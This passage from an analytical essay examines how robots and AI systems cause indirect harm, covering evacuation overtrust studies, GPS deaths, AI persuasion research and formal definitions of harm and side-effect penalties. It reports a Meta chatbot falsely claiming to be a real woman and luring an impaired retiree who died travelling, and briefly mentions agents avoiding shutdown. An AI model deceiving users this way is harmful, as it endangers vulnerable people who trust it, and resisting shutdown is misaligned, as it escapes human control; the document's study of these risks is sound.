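People have been less forgiving of robots on a screen. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online workers find their way out of two virtual mazes, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or drove to a corner and stopped. After poor guidance, self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent, and people's answers about trust closely matched their decisions to use the robot. (The group submitted this paper a year before the smoke experiment appeared, so it is a contrasting result, not a failed replication.)

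A robot's mistake reduces people's trust in it only if they notice the mistake. In a pilot study, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

Wagner reports a later virtual experiment that varied both the robot's record and the behaviour of other people. In one version, the robot led the participant all the way to the exit. In the other, robots stood at junctions and each pointed the way to the next. The percentages are the shares of participants who followed.

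| Situation | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | under 12% | 3% |

Most people still followed a guide robot after it made a mistake, as long as there was no crowd to follow instead. A crowd had more effect than a mistake on whether people followed the robot. In simulations by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), people followed a robot against the crowd more often if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one.

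There is little evidence from physical robots. Wagner says that his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with real robots had mixed results. The only test of a physical robot he knew of from outside his laboratory found that the robot got about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow its guidance. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people during an evacuation with a real robot, but their aim was to predict how evacuees move, not to repeat the 2016 test. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with real smoke and a robot that had just failed. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still maintains that people tend to overtrust robots.

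One possible reason for the gap between real and virtual results is that fear increases trust. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may be more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. This is plausible, but the physical and virtual experiments also differed in other ways. The effect of authority is not limited to robots. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) put 131 people in a simulated metro fire with human wardens. The wardens' influence on which exit people chose depended on how much authority they appeared to have.

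The rate at which people follow faulty robots has ranged from 2 or 3 per cent to nearly everyone, depending on the situation, so the 2016 result shouldn't be treated as a general rate. Even a low rate matters in a large building. If 12 per cent of the 300 people in the hall with two doors followed a robot towards a locked exit, that would be 36 people.

Wagner proposes design principles for evacuation robots. The first is to do no harm, which includes not sending people towards danger by mistake, and another is to be authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures. These two can conflict. Suppose that N people see the robot, a share q of them follow it, and its directions are right with probability p. If following right directions raises a person's chance of survival by b, and following wrong ones lowers it by h, the expected number of extra survivors is

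N × q × (p × b − (1 − p) × h)

Authority increases q, which makes a gain or a loss larger but cannot turn a loss into a gain. If wrong directions do nine times as much harm as right ones do good, the robot has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time for following it to do more good than harm on average. Wagner accepts the implication that having no evacuation robots is better than having ones that may increase the risk.

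### Deaths involving navigation devices

Satellite navigation gives a much larger record of people acting on a machine's directions. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) searched English-language news from 2010 onwards and found 158 separate incidents in which a navigation device played a part. Fifty-two people died, including two children, in 45 incidents according to the paper's text, or 44 according to a table. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries.

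Of the incidents, 90 were crashes and 31 left people stranded or stuck. The most common technical cause, where the reports had enough detail to identify one, was missing or incorrect information about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. This was a factor in 64 incidents.

One driver's navigation device told him to turn right at night, and he turned onto a railway track beside the slip road he needed. A train destroyed his car ten kilometres later, though he jumped out in time. Lin and colleagues think the device probably also misled him by showing him on the right route, because navigation software corrects small errors in position by moving the car to the nearest road on the map. Another driver, also at night, followed an instruction to take the first left at a roundabout, which was correct if it meant the first legal left. But the first left was the exit ramp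 of a motorway, and she died driving the wrong way along it.

Not all of the 52 deaths are cases of misinformation, since a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a screen has not acted on a false belief about the road. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a nonessential feature, such as map zoom.

News reports are also a poor source of statistics. Journalists are more likely to cover an accident if someone dies, so the share of fatal incidents may be too high, but many deaths may be missing because no witness or record showed what directions the device had given the driver. Almost all the articles (97 per cent) came from five English-speaking countries. The study cannot give a rate of deaths per journey, and it notes that the devices have probably saved many lives too. It does show that people sometimes die because they follow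 a machine's directions, even though no machine has touched them.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

Unlike a navigation device, which gives short instructions, a robot that runs a language model can argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well such models change people's minds. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement with a stance on a 100-point scale before and after.

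Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

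The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A robot speaking at 150 words a minute would need about two minutes for a 294-word reply, and few people in a smoky corridor will wait that long. So in an evacuation, a robot's apparent authority probably matters more than its skill in argument.

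Another finding, more directly relevant to injury, is that participants could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An electrician can check whether a wire is live with a voltage tester, which is easier than checking a claim about immigration policy in the middle of a chat, but she will only do so if she thinks the check is worth making.

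The effects on opinion mostly wore off. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about politics but much less so about physical safety, because a person misled by a robot could touch a live wire within seconds.

### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, left for New York to meet a woman he had been chatting with online, who was actually a chatbot made by Meta. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that the chatbot had told him it was real, invited him to visit and given him a false address. The investigation also found that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real people.

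The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* reports that Wongbandue had had a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost while out walking. His family tried to stop him from going to New York. While trying to catch a train in the dark, he fell in a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support, according to NDTV.

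OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classifies the chatbot's deception as having "directly led to" the man's injury and death, the same words the OECD used about the Cruise taxis. This is a monitor's label for news reports, not a finding by a court or a coroner. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot makers over other deaths, but their claims about cause are allegations unless a court upholds them.

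If the reporting is right, Wongbandue's death depended on the invitation, because he would not have been in that car park without it. His belief that somebody was waiting for him mattered, but the false address made no difference. He never got far enough to use it, and a real address in New York would have sent him to the same train.

### Whether a free choice breaks the chain

The electrician, the drivers and Wongbandue all moved under their own power. A manufacturer can argue that when an adult weighs what she hears and then acts, her decision is the real cause of what follows, and the machine only provided the occasion for it. This argument has some merit, because a shop that sells a kitchen knife doesn't stab the person whom the buyer later attacks.

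The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known answer in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They hold that a later human act can break the chain between an earlier act and a harm only if the later act is free, deliberate and informed. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. As the flames are dying, a second man, unconnected to the first, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would have caused it. Unlike the breeze, the second man knew what he was doing and chose to do it. An act is not fully free if someone does it to escape danger, and not informed if she is mistaken about the relevant facts.

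Suppose an evacuee follows a robot to a locked door and dies there. She chose to follow it, but her choice was not informed, because she thought the door would open. It was also hardly free, because she was running from a fire. On Hart and Honoré's view, her decision therefore does not break the causal chain between the robot and her death. A manufacturer's defence that the person's own decision caused the harm fails in most cases of successful deception, because the false belief that leads someone to act also keeps the act from being informed.

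A second evacuee has watched the robot circle the wrong room twice, and somebody has told her that it is broken. She still walks past an exit sign and follows the robot into a dark room full of furniture. Her act breaks the causal chain if being "informed" only requires having the evidence in front of her, but not if it requires having understood that the room led nowhere.

The stricter reading seems better. The man with the petrol knows that he is feeding a fire, but this woman would turn round at once if she realised where she was going. Her carelessness may make her partly responsible, but that does not mean that the robot's directions did not contribute to her death. The causal chain would break if she knew the robot was wrong and followed its directions anyway to film what happened.

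If designers can expect people to follow a robot's misleading information without checking it, they should plan for that mistake and not count on it as an excuse. Half of the participants in the main 2016 experiment had good reason to doubt the robot, and they followed it anyway. A critic can reply that at some point not looking is a choice. Lin and colleagues mention a tourist who drove a rental car across a beach and into the ocean, and it is hard to describe him as merely uninformed. But that judgment depends on what he believed as he reached the water, and other people's hindsight is poor evidence of that.

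Researchers disagree about who should do more to prevent navigation accidents. Lin and colleagues want better devices, such as ones that prompt drivers to look around when the car's position keeps failing to match the map. They note that blanket warnings to pay attention are known not to work. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes the work of a more recent team that favours giving drivers more responsibility. Even if a driver has a duty to look where she is going, the device's directions could still have caused her crash.

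Wongbandue's decision to travel does not break the causal chain either, because he believed that the woman was real, and his stroke may have made it harder for him to realise that she wasn't. But Hart and Honoré also allow a coincidence to break the chain. If a robot sends someone down the wrong street and a tree happens to fall on her, the robot has not caused her death in their sense, even though she would have lived if she had gone the right way. Wongbandue's fall in a car park resembles the tree's in that it could have happened on any journey. But a man in his condition was much more likely to fall while catching a train in the dark than at home, and he was there because of the invitation. That makes his fall less of a coincidence than the tree's, though how much less depends on medical details that are unclear from the news reports.

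## Definitions of harm that count indirect chains

A measure of harm would have to compare how a person fares after the robot's action with how she would have fared otherwise in order to count deaths from a false message or a blocked exit. Some researchers have tried to state which harms a robot must avoid, and others have tried to penalise large changes of any kind.

### Constraints on a planner

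Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn Asimov's law into something a planner could follow. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as told but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

They propose two kinds of constraint. Let C be a statement about the world, such as "the exit is clear". The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids any action that makes C false. The constraint restore(C) lets the robot make C false for a while, as long as C is true again when the robot has finished. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the robot's jth action, a plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) when

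if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n

The constraint restore(C) applies only to the final state Wₙ, and the robot may leave C false in that state if its goal requires it. A human order therefore overrides a restore constraint, but a dont-disturb constraint overrides a human order.

Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can look for a way to prevent the effect, take a precaution that keeps the constraint true, or drop the action. For example, if every crate must be in the gripper or resting on something, the robot could put the crate down before opening its gripper.

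The choice between the two constraints matters for a robot in a doorway. With restore("the exit is clear"), the robot may stand there for an hour as long as it leaves at the end, and a fire could start while it is blocking the exit.

Weld and Etzioni don't define harm, so the designer has to write each condition C. Each action's description also has to list every change the action makes. If the description of "open gripper" doesn't mention that the crate falls, the planner finds no conflict. They also assume that the robot has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that only the robot changes the world, which rules out a fire starting on its own or a person walking under the crate.

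The constraints also don't require a robot to fix problems that existed before it arrived. If the electrician already wrongly believes that the power is off when the robot arrives, the robot need not correct her. Weld and Etzioni consider extending the constraints to make robots prevent harm by others, which they call vigilance. They expect that people would find this very annoying, and that a vigilant robot might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

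### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), replace the list of forbidden conditions with a comparison. They start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Their definition needs a causal model, which is a causal graph with equations for how each variable depends on its causes. It also needs a utility function U, which scores how well the person fares, and a default action ā to compare with. Leaving out background conditions, the harm done by action a when the outcome is y is

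h(a, y) = Σ P(Yā = y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y\*, and Yā is the outcome that the default action would have produced. In words, one takes each outcome that the default might have led to, given what actually happened, and asks how much better off the person would have been. If she would have been no better off, that outcome counts as zero. The harm is the average of these differences, weighted by probability.

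Averaging again over the outcomes that action a might have gives its expected harm, which one can calculate before acting. Benefit has a mirror-image definition, and Richens and colleagues prove that

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm

Their main example shows why harm should be weighed separately from benefit. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. The first treatment kills nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is therefore 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. An agent that gives harm 1 + λ times the weight of benefit, with λ above zero, will prefer the first.

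### A blocked door in numbers

Suppose a robot parks in the only doorway of a room where one person is working. The chance of a fire while it is there is 0.001. In a fire, she has a 0.02 chance of dying if the door is clear and a 0.2 chance if the robot is in the way. These numbers are invented. Let U be 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and let the default action be to park beside the doorway. Then

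expected harm = 0.001 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.00018

or one death in about 5,600 such occasions. The contact force is zero wherever the robot parks. If 10,000 robots each did this once, the expected number of extra deaths would be 1.8.

The calculation assumes that anyone who would die with the door clear would also die with it blocked. If the robot sometimes kept people from running into worse smoke, the expected harm could be as high as 0.0002 and the expected benefit as high as 0.00002, but the difference between them would still be 0.00018.

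The definition also applies after the event. If there was a fire and the person died behind the robot, the harm is 0.18 / 0.2, or 0.9, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she would have lived had the robot parked elsewhere.

The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* define a version of harm that counts only chosen causal paths and holds everything off those paths at its actual value. Richens and colleagues call harm "direct" if the action affects the outcome with no variable in between, and "indirect" if the effect passes through another variable. This classification depends on which variables the modeller includes, so it doesn't match the distinction between harm through a robot's contact load and harm by other routes. But the method works for any path. The harm from parking in the doorway is zero along the path through contact load and 0.00018 along the path through the blocked exit.

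Some objectives depend only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, pursuing any such objective leads to needless harm after some change in the environment. Harm is needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person. The safety margin under a force limit is an objective of this kind.

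### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- she ends up below the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a stricter notion, "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have left her even worse off.

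One tests for causation by changing the action, keeping some other facts as they actually were, and seeing whether the outcome changes. An action sometimes passes this test even though the person would have been no better off without it.

The main example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The rules allow its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

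The dispute is about which alternatives belong in the model. After a death in a doorway blocked by a robot, the manufacturer might say that the robot had to stop there or hit someone, while the family might say it could have stopped a metre earlier.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the definition to amounts of harm. The amount is the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. This gives an expected harm of 0.16 for the weaker treatment and 0.2 for the stronger, where Richens and colleagues get 0 and 0.1. The weaker treatment now does some harm because Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and some patients who die after the weaker treatment would have survived with the stronger one.

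### Penalties for lost options

Both definitions need a utility function for the person. Other researchers try to avoid specifying harms at all by penalising a robot for reducing what it can do afterwards. They reason that most serious damage is hard to undo, so it closes off options.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply this to agents that learn from rewards. Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. If the current state is x and the baseline state for comparison is x′, the penalty is

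d = (1 / |S|) × Σ max{R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0}

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

A poor baseline can make an agent behave badly. In one simulated test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible. In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

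The penalty doesn't rank harms by importance. Suppose a model contains only a person, who is alive or dead, and a vase, which is intact or broken. At the start, the robot can reach all four possible states. Killing the person makes two of them permanently unreachable, and so does breaking the vase. If reachability ignores travel time, the penalty is 0.5 in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but then someone has to judge which harms are worse.

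Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve from state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. In small simulated worlds, as few as five were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent.

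The simplest version failed a test in which the effect took two steps to appear, so Turner and colleagues also tested agents that predicted what would follow, up to the ninth step. These agents would still not predict that the badly placed bottle will fall the next day.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the penalty's weight during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

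When each action is compared with doing nothing, a robot that does nothing is not penalised. A robot may be penalised for entering the doorway, if its model predicts a fire, but not for staying there once the fire has started. Attainable utility preservation could even penalise it for driving away, because the method counts gains in options as well as losses, and a survivor's help could make some goals easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues have a good reason to count gains, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains options, and they want to discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues admit a related problem. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee inside.

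### Empowerment

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation protect the robot's own options. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), propose that robots should also preserve people's ability to act. Empowerment measures how much a person's choices can affect what happens next, as the largest amount of information that her actions can carry into her future situation:

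empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is her sequence of actions, S′ is the situation she later observes, I is the information A and S′ share, in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing her actions. If every action has a predictable result, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can bring about. If she can reach 64 places within a minute, she has 6 bits. If a robot blocks the door and leaves her 16 places, she has 4 bits, and if she dies, she has none. She loses the first 2 bits as soon as the robot stops in the doorway, even if there is never a fire.

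But empowerment depends only on how many options a person has, regardless of which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy a vase and leave empowerment unchanged by making something else possible. Similarly, if a robot blocked the fire exit and opened a cellar with just as many places to stand, the person's empowerment would still be 6 bits, even though they would have no way out.

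### What the measures register

| Measure | Falling object | Blocked exit | Another machine | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dont-disturb and restore | If the designer forbids it | If the designer forbids it | If the designer forbids it | If the model includes beliefs and the designer forbids it |
| Counterfactual harm | Yes | Yes, unless stopping is the default | Yes | Yes, if the model includes beliefs |
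| Causal account of Beckers and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model includes beliefs |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility | If the model predicts the damage | For entering, not for staying | If the model predicts the damage | If the model predicts the injury |
| A person's empowerment | Once it injures her | At once | Once it injures her | Once it injures her |

Deception is the hardest route to harm for these measures to detect, because a lie changes what a person will do more than what she can do. The electrician who is falsely told that the power is off can still walk away or use her voltage tester, so her empowerment does not change. Relative reachability hardly changes either, because the robot can still correct the lie. A penalty on lost options would therefore count the lie only if the robot's model predicted that she would believe it and touch the wire.

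The two definitions based on causation can account for deception if her belief is one of the variables. Suppose the false message raises the chance that she touches the wire from 0.01 to 0.6, and that touching it kills one person in 20. The expected harm is then 0.59 × 0.05, or 0.0295, which is more than 160 times the figure for the blocked door. A machine may not be able to estimate such probabilities, however.

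### Choosing the default

The protective stop is an obvious default action for a force-limited robot, since the robot already falls back on it when something goes wrong. But an action that is the same as the default can't do counterfactual harm, so a robot that stops in a doorway and stays there would count as harming nobody, even if people trapped behind it die.

Beckers and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody counts as causing no harm. Making standard practice the default doesn't solve the problem either. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction, she has harmed the patient, but her action doesn't count as harm because it was the default.

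Richens and colleagues reply that no single default suits every question, just as one can't ask whether a treatment is effective without saying what it is compared with. The default is no treatment when the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, and standard treatment when the question is whether a doctor harmed a patient by failing to treat him.

This is a good answer for someone investigating a death. It is less helpful for a safety standard, which has to set the default before anyone is hurt, and manufacturers have an interest in a lenient default. The default level of well-being that Beckers and colleagues use is also open to dispute. They think a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in countries where he can't. The choice is easy for deaths, though, because hardly anyone would deny that a person at work can expect to stay alive.

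### When the person would have died anyway

Suppose a robot drops a crate on a worker and kills him a second before a collapsing shelf would have. He would also have died in the default case, where the robot keeps hold of the crate, so if we simply compare the two outcomes, we find no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it is a standard objection to defining harm by comparison.

Both groups can count this as harm. Richens and colleagues would exclude the path through the shelf and measure only what the crate did by itself. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the shelf did not kill him, in which case he would have lived if the robot had not dropped the crate. Beckers and colleagues object that excluding paths lets the modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer, and Richens and colleagues object that a test which may hold any fact fixed finds harm where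 there is none.

In their counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer attempts a rescue, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, another will. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as harm. That seems wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

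Pre-emption could let robot manufacturers escape responsibility. Suppose two robots from different companies stop one behind the other in a corridor, and a person trapped behind them dies in a fire. Moving either robot alone would not have saved her, so each company can say that its robot made no difference. By the test of Beckers and colleagues, only the robot she reached first caused her death. For preventing accidents, it makes more sense to treat the two robots as a single obstacle and compare it with a clear corridor.

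### Omission

A delivery robot might roll past a worker caught in a baler without pressing the stop button. The philosophical literature usually illustrates such omissions with a milder example, in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him.

Both groups use defaults to distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. If nobody expects a delivery robot to watch the baler, its default is to roll past, so it does no harm by doing that. If a robot's job is to watch the baler, its default is to press the button, so failing to press it can count as harm. The robot that warned about every wet floor for a month is more like the second robot, because people have come to rely on its warnings.

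A default action works better here than a default level of well-being. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Eve, who robs Bob but would not have dared to if he had been holding a golf club. Alice could have given him one of hers but had no duty to. The robbery counts as harm only if Bob's default level is higher than what he has left, but then Alice also harmed him by keeping her clubs. Similarly, if the worker's default level is high enough for the baler to have harmed him, the passing delivery robot harmed him too. Default actions avoid this problem because each person or machine can have its own.

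### Chains with no obvious end

If a definition counts harm through causal chains of any length, almost any act contributes to somebody's death. A robot in a busy lobby might delay 1,000 people a day by ten seconds each, so that they reach the next road slightly later and meet different traffic. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident that day, delayed or not, and the delay changes only who dies. The expected number of people who die because of the delay is then about 0.001 a day, more than five times the expected harm from the blocked door.

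The delay also saves about 0.001 people a day, so an agent that weighs harm and benefit equally can ignore the delay, but a harm-averse agent can't because it gives the deaths more weight than the lives saved. If λ were large enough, the robot would hardly ever do anything except its default action.

A definition could use foreseeability as a cut-off, counting a death only if someone could have seen beforehand that the action made it more likely. The robot's delay in the lobby would then not count as harm, because nobody can tell which people it will endanger and each person's chance of dying is the same with or without it. Blocking the door would count, because any competent designer could see that it raises a particular person's risk tenfold in a fire. Foreseeability has to mean what a competent designer could have found out, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid responsibility by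 not looking. However, this cut-off cannot distinguish between the two treatments, the case counterfactual harm was designed for, because each gives a patient the same 80 per cent chance of survival.

Another option is to ignore harms below some probability. Beckers and colleagues discuss drivers who prefer to travel at the speed limit, although driving at 80 per cent of it would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death. The researchers can explain this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. But they note that people sometimes give small probabilities too much weight, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001 and more people died as a result.

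Whether a risk exceeds a threshold would also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A 0.001 chance of fire might be above the threshold, but if the model lists 1,000 places where the fire could start, each with a one-in-a-million chance, all of them might fall below it. A risk that is negligible for one robot may also be significant for 10,000 robots. Any threshold should therefore apply to the total risk from a fleet.

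A cut-off based on intention would count only deaths that someone meant to cause. This makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but it would leave out deaths caused by the box that a robot nudges off a shelf, the stalled taxi and the outdated evacuation announcement. Intention is more useful as an addition to foreseeability. If someone programs a robot to start a long and unlikely chain of events in the hope of killing a particular person, the death should count despite its low probability.

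## How well hazard analysis and AI models foresee indirect harm

Estimating an action's counterfactual harm in advance requires knowing what the action might lead to. Engineers can try to predict this when they design a robot and its workplace, or the robot's software can try to predict it while the robot is running.

### What the standards list

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the standard for finished industrial installations, covers much more than contact. The clause on power and force limiting takes up about three of its more than 200 pages, and two annexes on contact limits and how to test them add about 28. Other clauses deal with hazardous energy, unexpected start-up, span of control, adjacent robot cells and the stopping of associated equipment. An engineer who follows these clauses will think about how a robot can trigger another machine.

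The other indirect routes to harm get less attention. The only heading about falling comes under "vertical transfer components", which move things up and down within an installation. Clauses on power loss and grippers are also relevant to dropped loads. A clause on trapping applies to the safeguarded space around the robot, so it may not cover trapping in a corridor outside that space. The closest heading to false beliefs is "Status indication and warning devices".

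ISO explains that robots have too many uses for anyone to list every significant hazard. Even two robots with the same kind of job can pose different hazards, because one may handle a small hot metal bolt and the other a large box of paper tissues. So although the standard lists significant hazards in an eight-page annex, it also requires a risk assessment for each installation.

The current edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, has a clause on "incorrect" decisions (ISO, 2014). BSI, the British standards body, tells consumers that manufacturers should assess these along with navigational errors. In the draft revision that ISO circulated in August 2024, the corresponding clause is headed "Autonomous decisions and actions". The new heading may be just an editorial change, but a wider clause would make sense, because a robot can decide correctly on the information it has and still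 block somebody's escape.

The draft also has a clause headed "Moving robot in emergency situations", which comes closest to the blocked-exit problem. However, its definition of a hazardous obstacle is an object that can cause harm if it touches or collides with the robot. This doesn't cover a robot that stops in a doorway and blocks people's way.

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. A test in ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, which was at the committee stage in April 2025, would partly measure obstruction. A robot travels among real people as they walk about, and testers record how long the robot takes and how much the people change their speed. The results would show whether a robot slows a crowd down, but not what happens when it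 breaks down in a doorway.

### Analysing the command "stop in place"

Many hazard analyses start from parts that might fail, but when a robot makes a protective stop in a doorway, every part may be working. The sensor may have detected the contact, the brakes may have held, and the software may have done what its programmers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly for accidents of this kind, in which working parts interact dangerously.

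An STPA analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as people being unable to leave a burning room. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including managers and operators as well as software. Each controller acts on its own model of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date. For every command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

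| How the command can be unsafe | Example for "stop in place" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The robot keeps rolling towards a child |
| Giving it creates a danger | The robot stops in a doorway during a fire |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot stops just after entering the doorway, when it could have stopped before |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stays put after the person it touched has moved away, and a queue forms behind it |

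The last step is to identify what could cause each of these. The robot might stay in the doorway because nobody connected it to the fire alarm, because its map doesn't mark the door as an escape route, or because the only person who knows how to release the brakes has left the building. Each cause can be turned into a requirement, such as that the robot must not enter a doorway until the far side is clear.

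With STPA, an analyst can identify the risk that a robot will block an exit without using a formula for harm, but only if the analyst thinks of a fire. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't show whether robots that stop readily cause more deaths than robots that keep moving.

The method suits a factory cell better than a home because the danger of a command depends on the circumstances, which vary more in a home. Suppose five yes-or-no facts decide whether stopping is safe: whether the robot is in an escape route, whether an alarm is sounding, whether it is holding a load over someone, whether it is blocking a light beam and whether it is on a slope. These facts have 32 combinations, and checking each for the four kinds of unsafe command gives 128 entries, which an engineer could review in a day or two. Twenty such facts would give more than four million entries.

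In practice an analyst would group similar cases and skip the irrelevant ones. In a factory, somebody knows which machines are present, keeps the public out and can repeat the analysis when the layout changes. But a family that buys a gas heater or moves a wardrobe into the hall won't call in a safety engineer, so the robot would have to foresee much of the indirect harm itself.

### Winfield's consequence engine

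*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early attempt to give a robot this kind of foresight, called a consequence engine. A small wheeled robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before moving, it simulated each possible next action, predicted what would happen to itself and anyone nearby, and ruled out or favoured actions based on the results.

In the experiments, a second robot played a person heading for a virtual hole in the floor. The first robot predicted the fall and moved into the other's path, and the "person" swerved to avoid a collision. The first robot thus prevented indirect harm without touching anyone. Blocking someone's route during a fire can kill them, and it helped here only because the robot had simulated what lay ahead.

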